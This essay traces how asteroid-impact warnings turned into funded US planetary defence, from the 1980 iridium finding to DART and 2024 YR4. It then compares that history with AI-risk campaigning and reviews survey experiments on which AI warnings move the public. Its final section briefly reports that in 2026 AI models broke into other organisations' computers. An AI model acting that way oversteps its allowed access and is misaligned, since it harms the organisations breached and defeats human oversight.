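In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that a layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out held unusually large amounts of iridium. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and much more common in meteorites, so they concluded that a huge asteroid had struck the planet. Geologists later identified the crater, about 200 kilometres across, in Mexico. NASA held a workshop in 1981 on the danger to people, but the proceedings were never published, according to *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993).

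The asteroid hazard had a "giggle factor" in Washington. According to an account quoted in Cosmic Tusk's *Random Tusks*, members of Congress were not getting letters from constituents whose relatives had been killed by an asteroid. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman suspected that NASA did little at first because it feared ridicule. In *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1999) also recalled that one head of the agency's science programme thought the hazard scientifically unimportant.

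The researchers had one well-placed supporter, George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House committee that oversaw NASA. In 1991 Congress asked the agency to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. The NASA astronomer David Morrison later told Congress in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that there had been very little support outside Brown's committee at the time. Sagan also had a sympathetic senator, but Brown's committee could order NASA to produce a plan.

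Nobody expected voters to demand one. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked with Morrison and Chapman, noted that people tend to see nature as benign and to fear technology more. They usually prepare for a natural disaster only after experiencing one, and nobody alive had been through a large asteroid impact.

### The odds of dying from an asteroid

Chapman and Morrison countered the ridicule by comparing asteroids with ordinary dangers. In a January 1994 paper in Nature, they estimated the chance that an asteroid or comet would kill any given person. They used the craters that had built up on the Moon over billions of years, and telescope counts of asteroids near the Earth, to work out how often impacts happen.

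Small asteroids break up in the air, and medium-sized ones do local damage. Above a diameter of very roughly two kilometres, an impact would throw up enough dust to cause crop failures around the world. Morrison and colleagues expected an impact like this about twice in a million years. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, which they took to be 1.5 billion people. The rest is arithmetic, assuming a world population of 5.5 billion and a life of 70 years:

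| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 1.5 billion × 2 ÷ 1 million | 3,000 |
| One person's risk in a year | 3,000 ÷ 5.5 billion | About 1 in 1.8 million |
| One person's risk in a lifetime | 1.8 million ÷ 70 | About 1 in 26,000 |
| With 500 more deaths a year from tsunamis | 5.5 billion ÷ 3,500 ÷ 70 | About 1 in 22,000 |

They put the lifetime risk of being killed by an asteroid at about 1 in 20,000. Newspapers could easily report that an asteroid was as likely to kill their readers as a plane crash. Ball made this comparison in *Beware bolts from the blue*. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* attributes odds of 1 in 40,000 to the same Nature paper. Both figures fall within the range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000 given in Morrison and colleagues' chapter.

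The comparison with plane crashes is a little misleading, because planes crash every year, whereas nearly all the asteroid deaths would come in a single event after hundreds of thousands of quiet years. The figure of 1.5 billion deaths also came from the definition of a catastrophe, not from a model of failing harvests. But the estimate made asteroids look like the kind of risk governments already spend money on. For an average American, the estimated risk of dying in an impact was higher than the risk from earthquakes, floods or severe storms.

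It also showed astronomers what to look for. Impacts like the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 added only tens of deaths a year to the average. Impacts that could wipe out humanity added only about 50, because they are so rare. Most of the risk came from objects of intermediate size, just large enough to ruin harvests worldwide, so the researchers could argue for a search without relying on the risk of extinction.

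### From a proposal to a promise

Morrison led the group that answered Congress's first question, about finding asteroids. In 1992 it proposed the Spaceguard Survey, which would use six telescopes around the world and cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The name came from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, which probably did not help the group avoid ridicule. At the existing rate of discovery, a nearly complete count of the large asteroids would have taken several centuries. In NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, the group estimated that the new telescopes could do it in about 25 years.

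In July 1994 about 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks larger than the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collisions more than a year earlier, so people around the world were watching. That summer Sagan and Ostro argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* that a better estimate of the danger to the Earth was worth having because it was so cheap. Brown's committee told NASA to plan how to find 90 per cent of nearby objects larger than one kilometre within ten years, according to Morrison's later tribute to Brown.

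The comet drew attention to the risk of impacts, but Congress had already asked for a study and had a proposal. The comet's clearest effect was to shorten the timetable from 25 years to ten. It brought very little money. In early 1998 NASA was still spending only about $1.5 million a year on the search, and nobody had built the six telescopes.

### The false alarm of March 1998

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the world's clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid a mile wide, would pass very close to the Earth on 26 October 2028. His best estimate of the distance was 46,000 kilometres, about an eighth of the way to the Moon. A note for journalists added that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Marsden gave no odds, but other astronomers quickly worked out that his figures implied at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision.

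His figures were wrong. Astronomers know an asteroid's future position only within a region of uncertainty, and a collision is possible only if the Earth lies inside it. The simple estimate of 1 in 1,000 came from treating the region around XF11 as a circle with the Earth in it. Within hours, Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California calculated that the region was an ellipse more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, and that the Earth lay outside it.

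Marsden stood by his warning until the next day, when a colleague found the asteroid on photographs from 1990. With observations spanning eight years instead of three months, everyone agreed that it would pass about 960,000 kilometres away. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) put the probability of an impact at zero. Time's *Asteroid vs. Earth* ran the line "Doomsaying astronomer has egg on his face".

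Most astronomers told the Washington Post that science had worked as it should, since a public alert had led to better data (Sawyer, in *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*). Chapman called this a myth. He said the observations available by January had been enough to rule out a collision, but nobody had been funded or assigned to check them. Later calculations support him, though he was not a neutral witness. He had telephoned Marsden during the scare and begged him to compare notes with Yeomans.

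The alarm damaged the astronomers' reputation but helped their budget. A writer for the Mises Institute (1998), a libertarian think tank, treated the affair as a bid for tax money and quoted Marsden as admitting that the "side message" was "send money!" Yet asteroids became the second most common subject in the public's letters to NASA's chief, after the supposed face on Mars. In May a NASA official promised Congress that the agency would meet the 90 per cent goal, and NASA said it had doubled its spending on the search. The disaster film *Deep Impact* also opened that month, so these gains cannot be attributed to the scare alone.

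### Reporting rules and the Torino scale

Astronomers now had to decide when to tell the public about a possible impact. If they announced one before checking it, they could repeat the XF11 mistake, but checking in private looked like secrecy. In the spring of 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa found that an asteroid called 1999 AN10 had about a one in a billion chance of hitting Earth decades later. He asked colleagues to check his paper and then put it on his website without publicity. The moderator of an internet forum found it and accused astronomers of a cover-up.

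That June, at a conference in Turin, Milani put up a slide covered with a sheet of paper. He said it described another asteroid that might hit the Earth, and asked the audience to agree on rules for announcing possible impacts before he revealed it. By the last day they had draft rules, and he uncovered the slide. Under the rules, the asteroid didn't need a special review because it was too small and its chance of impact, less than one in a million, was too low. For more serious cases, astronomers agreed to a voluntary system in which a group of experts would check the calculation within 72 hours, before any announcement.

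The conference also endorsed a scale by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which became the Torino scale. It rates an object in whole numbers from 0 to 10, based on the probability of an impact in the next hundred years and the energy the impact would release. A 0 means that the object will almost certainly miss or is too small to matter, and a 10 means a certain collision that would cause a global catastrophe. For a large asteroid, the line between 0 and 1 is a probability of about one in a million. Binzel had rated XF11 at 3.5 on an earlier five-point version, which shows that a rating can be wrong if the calculation behind it is wrong.

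NASA and the University of Pisa later automated much of the decision. Each runs a system that checks new observations and posts the odds of an impact online. This largely answers both complaints from the 1990s, because two groups calculate the odds independently and nobody has to decide whether to keep a result secret.

The rules did not stop alarming headlines. In 2003 British newspapers reported "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014" after the asteroid 2003 QQ47 scored a 1. In *Near Earth, but far out*, Kaplinsky (2003) mocked the "mysterious government body" that had publicised the asteroid, Britain's information centre on near-Earth objects. The rules also did not cover every case. For a few hours in January 2004, astronomers could not rule out an impact within two days and did not know whether to notify governments (SpaceRef (2004)). In 2005 astronomers reworded the scale so that the lower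 ratings called for astronomers' attention rather than public concern.

### Mellor's critique

In 1991 Congress also asked how to deflect or destroy an asteroid, which brought in people who had spent their careers on nuclear weapons and missile defence. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, argued that these people shaped the whole field. She pointed out that astronomers, despite their worries about weapons in space, repeatedly met scientists from Reagan's missile shield programme. She thought the astronomers had been drawn in by their own way of describing the danger. They told a story in which technology saves the world from an asteroid, much as in a film, and the weapons laboratories could supply that technology. In her view, civilian astronomy helped make war in space look legitimate.

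The astronomer David Morrison (2003) described a workshop at Los Alamos in January 1992 that Edward Teller, Sagan's old opponent, dominated. A paper by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood claimed that asteroids only four metres wide killed hundreds of people a year. Many speakers then proposed ways to shoot such objects down at the last moment, although Morrison and a colleague had already explained that objects of that size burn up in the air. The astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that four metres was about the size of a nuclear missile.

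Morrison's account, written four years before Mellor's article, also contains the best reply to it. The astronomers argued back, and Teller gradually accepted that the large asteroids mattered most and that a ground-based survey should come first. At a meeting in Erice, Sicily, in 1993, Teller wanted the group to endorse nuclear tests on real asteroids. Nearly everyone else refused, and after a long argument they signed a statement that "many of us" thought such tests could wait until there was a specific threat.

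Government spending also counts against the stronger version of Mellor's claim. For years nearly all of the money went on finding asteroids, and when NASA did try to deflect one, it used no explosives. But asteroid research did have military ties. The most productive search of the late 1990s used US Air Force technology and money. In spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002), a critic noted that Dana Rohrabacher, the congressman who chaired the House space subcommittee, wanted to link asteroid defence with missile defence. Chapman, an insider, wrote in 1999 that the self-interest of both astronomers and former cold warriors had distorted funding proposals.

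Sagan worried that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disputes that this is a serious danger, while Open Forum's *Planet wars* raises a similar concern about NASA's deflection test.

In 1995 Teller told a planetary defence workshop that mathematicians could multiply a huge disaster by a tiny probability, but that politicians looked mainly at what might happen during their terms of office. He suggested talking instead about asteroids a hundred metres wide. He said there was a few per cent chance that one would hit in the next century, and that it would come without warning and could kill millions, although telescopes costing about ten million dollars could give a week's notice. He called this a "scandal" that people could understand. Congress later moved towards this focus on smaller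 asteroids.

### The law, the office and the budget

By 2009 NASA had found nearly 90 per cent of the asteroids larger than one kilometre, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). In 2011 the agency announced that it had passed the 90 per cent goal, with 911 found out of an estimated 981. Astronomers in 1999 had thought there were about 1,600, so some of the progress came from a lower estimate. But anyone could check the catalogue, and none of the asteroids in it was on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Astronomers had not deflected any asteroids, but their search had removed most of the risk that Chapman and Morrison had estimated.

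Congress had already set a harder goal in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, which directed NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020 (B612 Foundation). An object of that size could devastate a region but would not threaten civilisation. Congress provided too little money for the search, and NASA had found only about 40 per cent by the deadline. Among the four steps of policy uptake, the law is a weak example of binding rules because it binds a government agency and sets no penalty for failure.

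Real money came later, and impacts were only one of the reasons for it.

| Year | NASA's budget for asteroid hazards | What helped to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About $4 million | The two search mandates |
| 2012 | About $20 million | President Obama's plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | About $40 million | The Chelyabinsk explosion |
| 2019 | About $150 million | Construction of a deflection mission |

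On 15 February 2013 an asteroid 19 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shockwave broke windows and sent more than a thousand people to hospital (Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*). Nobody had detected the asteroid beforehand. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, still told a House committee that year that this was "not an issue that we should worry about in the near term" (Marks (2015), in *Heaven Can’t Wait*). NASA's budget for asteroid hazards doubled within about a year of the explosion, but it had already grown fivefold before then.

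In 2013, the United Nations also endorsed the International Asteroid Warning Network, in which observatories share data and issue alerts, and a second group in which space agencies plan missions. Experts had been drafting the proposals for both groups for years, and the proposals were already on the agenda of a UN committee in Vienna the week of the Chelyabinsk explosion. The explosion made them harder to ignore. At an earlier workshop, participants had agreed that very few government officials knew much about the hazard (Secure World Foundation).

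NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, after its inspector general had criticised the loose management of its asteroid work. By then ridicule was a much smaller problem. *The Broken Shield* (Scoles, 2021) still mentioned the "giggle factor", but the article was about gaps in a defence that already had an office, observatories and a mission on the way.

### A deflection test and a real scare

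In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft the weight of a small car into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission, called the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), was meant to show that a collision could change an asteroid's path. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 32 minutes, from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. The recoil from rock flying off the surface pushed the asteroid much harder than the spacecraft alone could have done.

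The push changed the asteroid's speed by only a few millimetres a second. A Los Alamos scientist explained in Time's *Look Out* that a small deflection grows with each orbit, so such a push can be enough if it comes years before a collision. This makes detecting asteroids early more important than having a powerful weapon.

The reporting rules faced a serious test two years later. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that might hit the Earth in December 2032. The chance of impact had reached 1.3 per cent when the warning network issued its first public notice (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026, *Enabling planetary defense*). It peaked at 3.1 per cent in February 2025, with a rating of 3 on the Torino scale. By mid-March it had fallen to about 0.001 per cent (Milligan, 2025, *Why we are so scared of space*).

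The rise was close to what astronomers expected, although it looked alarming. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere on a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the Earth is somewhere on that line. The chance of a collision is roughly 1 in 100. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Eventually the line becomes so short that it usually misses the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. Astronomers explained this in public while the odds were still rising. The two UN-endorsed groups followed procedures they had agreed in advance and, unlike in 1998, nobody had to retract anything.

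Kendal and colleagues concluded that governments need international agreements in place before the next such asteroid appears. It is still unclear who would have authorised a mission to deflect YR4, or who would have been liable if a failed attempt had moved the point of impact from one country to another.

In the mid-1990s, members of Congress had needed persuading that the asteroid threat was real. By the mid-2020s NASA was asking for more than $250 million a year for planetary defence, mostly for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for the remaining 140-metre objects and is due for launch in 2027 or 2028. The European spacecraft Hera is on a mission to examine the damage at Dimorphos. At a House hearing in May 2025, NASA officials could not yet say how President Trump's budget plans would affect planetary defence (Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*).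 Previewing the hearing, Payload's *Congress Examines NASA’s Planetary Protection Duty* noted that many Americans considered protection from asteroids the agency's top priority.

### What AI advocates take from asteroids

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell returned to the comparison he had made at Davos and imagined an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because there would be no way to know in advance how long it would take.

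In an essay for Time in April 2023, Max Tegmark asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He said a survey of AI researchers had found the same level of concern about AI, and that the response resembled the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and television hosts laugh off a comet. The film's makers had meant the comet to stand for climate change.

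The 3.1 per cent for YR4 came from measured positions and laws of motion that astronomers accept, and a few more weeks of observation settled the question. The 10 per cent for AI summarises opinions from a survey that only about one in six invited researchers answered. Marsden and Yeomans could resolve their dispute in a day because they accepted the same equations. AI researchers have no equations they could use to determine which of two experts is right about loss of control, and another year of data may leave them just as divided.

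Progress is also harder to measure for AI. Once astronomers have worked out a large asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century. An AI company that tests one model and finds it safe learns much less about the next one, which may be more capable and behave differently. The goal of finding 90 per cent of large asteroids within ten years has no obvious equivalent for AI, although a government could set checkable targets for something narrower, such as the share of advanced models that outside experts test before release.

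The asteroid researchers also had no powerful opponents, because no company profited from the asteroid threat or stood to lose business from bigger telescopes. Tegmark is asking governments to restrain some of the richest companies in the world, which can pay lobbyists to resist.

Governments were slow even without such opponents. Russell is probably right that they would act quickly against a known asteroid with a predicted impact date, since they took YR4 seriously within weeks. But for most of this history astronomers were warning about undiscovered asteroids, and NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. AI risk has no agreed date either, so the slow search for unknown asteroids is a better guide to how governments will respond than the emergency project Russell imagined.

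## Which warnings about AI move the public in controlled tests?

Experiments can show how the wording of a warning changes people's reactions, which the histories of nuclear winter and asteroids cannot. Researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their answers probably comes from the messages.

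Tests of AI warnings seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Warnings of extinction came last in two tests of what would make people act, but they raised concern about extinction in a separate test. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to change AI policy.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

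The poll used maximum difference scaling, in which respondents choose the best and worst of four messages. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average. A message scored above zero if people chose it as the best more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among the oldest respondents and Trump voters, so people did not reject every message about catastrophe.

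Existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups, so the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is an overstatement.

Another limit is that a forced choice has to put some theme last, even if all six would persuade people. The survey also had no control group that read nothing, so it could not show that even the messages about jobs would get anyone to sign a petition. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility. The wording of single messages also affected the results. One line about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result.

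Trippenbach and colleagues offered three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own experience. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledged that nobody had directly tested them on messages about AI.

The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation (which campaigns on AI risk), the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations (a Brussels think tank). They take the risk of extinction seriously. They plan to mobilise the public over everyday harms and win rules, such as independent audits and tests before release, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that the plan could produce only much smaller measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

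### A larger trial in Britain

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their plan before they collected data so that they could not quietly change which outcome they tested. They randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act.

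Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, with 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index rates each warning relative to the most effective one, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers would act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing takes little effort, but it is better evidence of commitment than a stated intention.

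Different messages came first in the two tests, partly because the tests compared different messages. The American survey had no environmental theme, and the British trial did not cover children who use AI companions. Extinction came last in both, despite the different countries and methods, so that result is more reliable than either test's top result. The British trial treated environmental harm and extinction as separate harms, so the success of its environmental message does not support Jaan Tallinn's idea of presenting extinction as an environmental risk.

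Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately in its Manifund proposal for tests like these, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The group's founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement, and its funders have included the Climate Emergency Fund. That background may have made it easier for the researchers to write persuasively about the environment than about extinction, and preregistration does not prevent this. But the group has no obvious wish to play down AI risk. In an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it warned that people might not see the full danger until it was too late to prevent it.

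### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics such as AlgorithmWatch say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

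The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms, which fits their readiness to act on jobs or the environment.

This is good evidence against the idea that readers who worry more about extinction must worry less about other AI harms, such as biased hiring software. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have time for only a few bills. Extinction could still displace other subjects in news coverage and legislation, and an experiment with headlines would not detect that.

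### An evening at Harvard

Headlines and short messages take seconds to read, but on 11 March 2026 an audience at Harvard University spent about an hour on the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions.

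In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after the event, and 89 of about 180 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent bracket to the 60–80 per cent one, but the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 people did not change their answer.

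Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections, but two people are far too few to tell.

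The audience was unusual from the start. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, and their median answer was 5 per cent, although they were not asked to assume unimpeded development. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to please the speaker, though the answers were anonymous. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, and his institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

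Still, the newcomers' response is a reason not to conclude from the message tests that warnings about extinction simply repel people. A long conversation leaves time to explain why a machine might cause extinction, unlike three short survey messages.

### What climate experiments found

Researchers have tested warnings about climate change for much longer than warnings about AI. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known evidence against frightening people. They gave 97 students an article about global warming that began with the same facts but ended with either the devastation to come or possible solutions. The hopeful ending made readers less sceptical about global warming, while the dire one made students who strongly believed that the world is fair more sceptical than before.

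Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a catastrophe which kills innocent people, including children, conflicts with the belief that people get what they deserve, and that some readers protect this belief by doubting the catastrophe. In a second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world was either just or unjust, then watched a frightening video about global warming. Those given the "just world" sentences were more sceptical about global warming afterwards and less willing to cut their own emissions.

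The same reaction could affect a warning that AI will kill everyone, since nearly all the victims would be innocent. But the samples were tiny, and the hopeful article in the first experiment had both a milder tone and a remedy, so readers may have responded to the remedy rather than the tone. An adviser could therefore describe the full danger and include a way to reduce it, as researchers at Johns Hopkins recommended after studying nuclear winter.

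Giving people a different reason to support a policy may not help much either. In *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath gave people different reasons for cutting greenhouse gases. Some read about the usual reason, reducing the risks of climate change, while others read about new technology and green jobs, stronger communities or better health. Across two experiments with 1,675 people in total, the alternative reasons did not increase support for climate policy. Messages about jobs may likewise fail to increase support for AI laws, even if people find them more compelling.

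The largest test took place in 63 countries. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues published *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* in 2024, with 59,440 participants. They compared 11 interventions that other researchers had proposed with a control group and measured four outcomes. Each had a different result:

- Belief in climate change rose by 2.3 per cent at most, after an exercise that made its effects feel closer.
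- Support for climate policies rose by 2.6 per cent at most, after people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation.
- Willingness to share information on social media rose by 12.1 per cent after a "doom and gloom" message meant to provoke negative emotions.
- No intervention persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

The doom and gloom message was very successful at getting people to share it, but it was among the messages that reduced tree planting. Participants may have planted fewer trees simply because they had already spent time on the intervention and wanted to finish.

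LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a test outside the laboratory. Researchers worked with Extinction Rebellion on Facebook advertisements for local climate events, which reached more than 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements urged people to come, while others politely invited them. The researchers' paper, *Tell Don't Ask*, recommends urging people. The test compared ways of asking people to act and did not examine how frightening to make the danger. AI campaigners could copy the method cheaply.

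### Belief, concern, support and action

Much of the disagreement disappears once the outcomes are separated.

| Outcome | A question that measures it | Result of a catastrophic warning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is human extinction from AI? | Average estimate up six points (Kestin and Soares) |
| Concern | How much does that worry you? | Up after catastrophic headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) |
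| Willingness to act | Would this message make you sign a petition? | Last of six themes (Trippenbach and colleagues); last in the index (Social Change Lab) |
| Support for a law | Should companies have to pass safety tests? | None of these AI studies isolated the effect |

A person can change on one of these without changing on the others. Suppose a voter hears Soares speak and raises their estimate of the chance of extinction from 10 to 30 per cent. They may worry more, but also decide that a petition is pointless against companies worth trillions of dollars. They may already have supported a law requiring safety tests because they distrusted the companies, in which case the talk did not change their support.

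People can think extinction from AI is fairly likely without worrying a lot about AI. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay for campaigners, cites an older American survey in which 22 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Fewer than 10 per cent said they worried a lot about AI in daily life, and 72 per cent said they worried little or not at all. This may be because 50 years is a long time and people often live with dangers they feel unable to change.

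"AI" also means different things to different people. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) included a pilot survey on how the public defines AI, run before any frames were tested, because earlier work by the same researchers had found that people did not understand AI well. Someone who thinks of a chatbot will probably find extinction less believable than someone who thinks of software that can act on its own.

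All of these tests recorded answers or small actions that took participants little effort, within minutes or hours of the message. None followed people for a year to see whether they joined an organisation or changed their vote. The review of framing experiments by Amsalem and Zoizner found negligible effects on behaviour, so a message that changes survey answers may still not persuade people to attend a public meeting.

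### The case for warning about extinction anyway

More than 200,000 people have signed ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, which says that AI "threatens human extinction" and calls on governments to introduce binding rules immediately. ControlAI campaigns for such rules, and the count leaves out people who saw the statement and ignored it. But a movement can begin with a committed minority, and an extinction warning may attract one even if it scores low on average in surveys.

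Advocates can also reply that the tests measured only how well a warning motivates people, not whether it is true. If extinction is a real possibility, a low score only means that people are reluctant to act on it. A doctor would not conceal a diagnosis because patients respond better to advice about diet. People who believe AI could kill everyone would also have to decide how honest it is to campaign only about jobs, and journalists might accuse them of hiding their real concern.

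A substitute message may also win the wrong policy. A campaign about job losses, for example, could lead to retraining programs, which would not stop a misaligned system. Trippenbach and colleagues' plan depends on campaigners linking everyday harms to rules that also cover catastrophic ones, and they call that outcome possible but not automatic.

Conversely, a movement about extinction alone drives away potential allies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts 300 people at an extinction march with hundreds of thousands who organise against local data centres. The comparison is a little unfair, because opponents of a data centre have a specific building to stop and a council meeting to attend. But one reader commented that they would join a movement about harms that are already visible and would not join one solely about extinction,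 partly because they thought it would help AI companies' marketing. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can talk about both extinction and present harms without making people care less about either.

The tests show that opening with extinction is a poor way to get strangers to sign a petition. They do not show whether extinction is a poor argument when someone has an hour to explain it, or how it affects an official whose job is to plan for unlikely disasters.

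### Opinion after the incidents of 2026

Seismic's survey and Social Change Lab's trial predate the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Polls from that autumn found widespread fear of catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative.

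The wording of a question strongly affects such numbers. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any answers. Only 9 per cent mentioned AI, against 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Some of the gap between 9 and 73 per cent arises because the polls were taken in different countries, two eventful years apart. But it is also much easier to agree that AI is worrying when a pollster brings it up than to think of it unprompted.

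Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) found that Americans were significantly more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, before ChatGPT. It is less clear that the summer's incidents contributed to this rise. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed, with 53 per cent expecting more harm in September. That question is about everyday life, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the answers.

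In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If the gap widens, AI could become a partisan issue, as climate change did, and a warning about extinction might then mark the speaker as a liberal.

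There is much more agreement about what government should do. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten Americans wanted their government to make human control of AI a priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which covered the same poll, reported that slightly fewer than half put the same importance on competing with China. The race frame, which had become prominent at Davos, was less persuasive to the public. In Britain, too,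 a survey of 2,774 adults for *UK Compass* found that people overwhelmingly favoured more active regulation.

However, respondents could call every issue important because they did not have to choose between them. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety, argued in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that large majorities already want more careful development, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Politicians can safely disappoint a majority whose votes depend on other issues.

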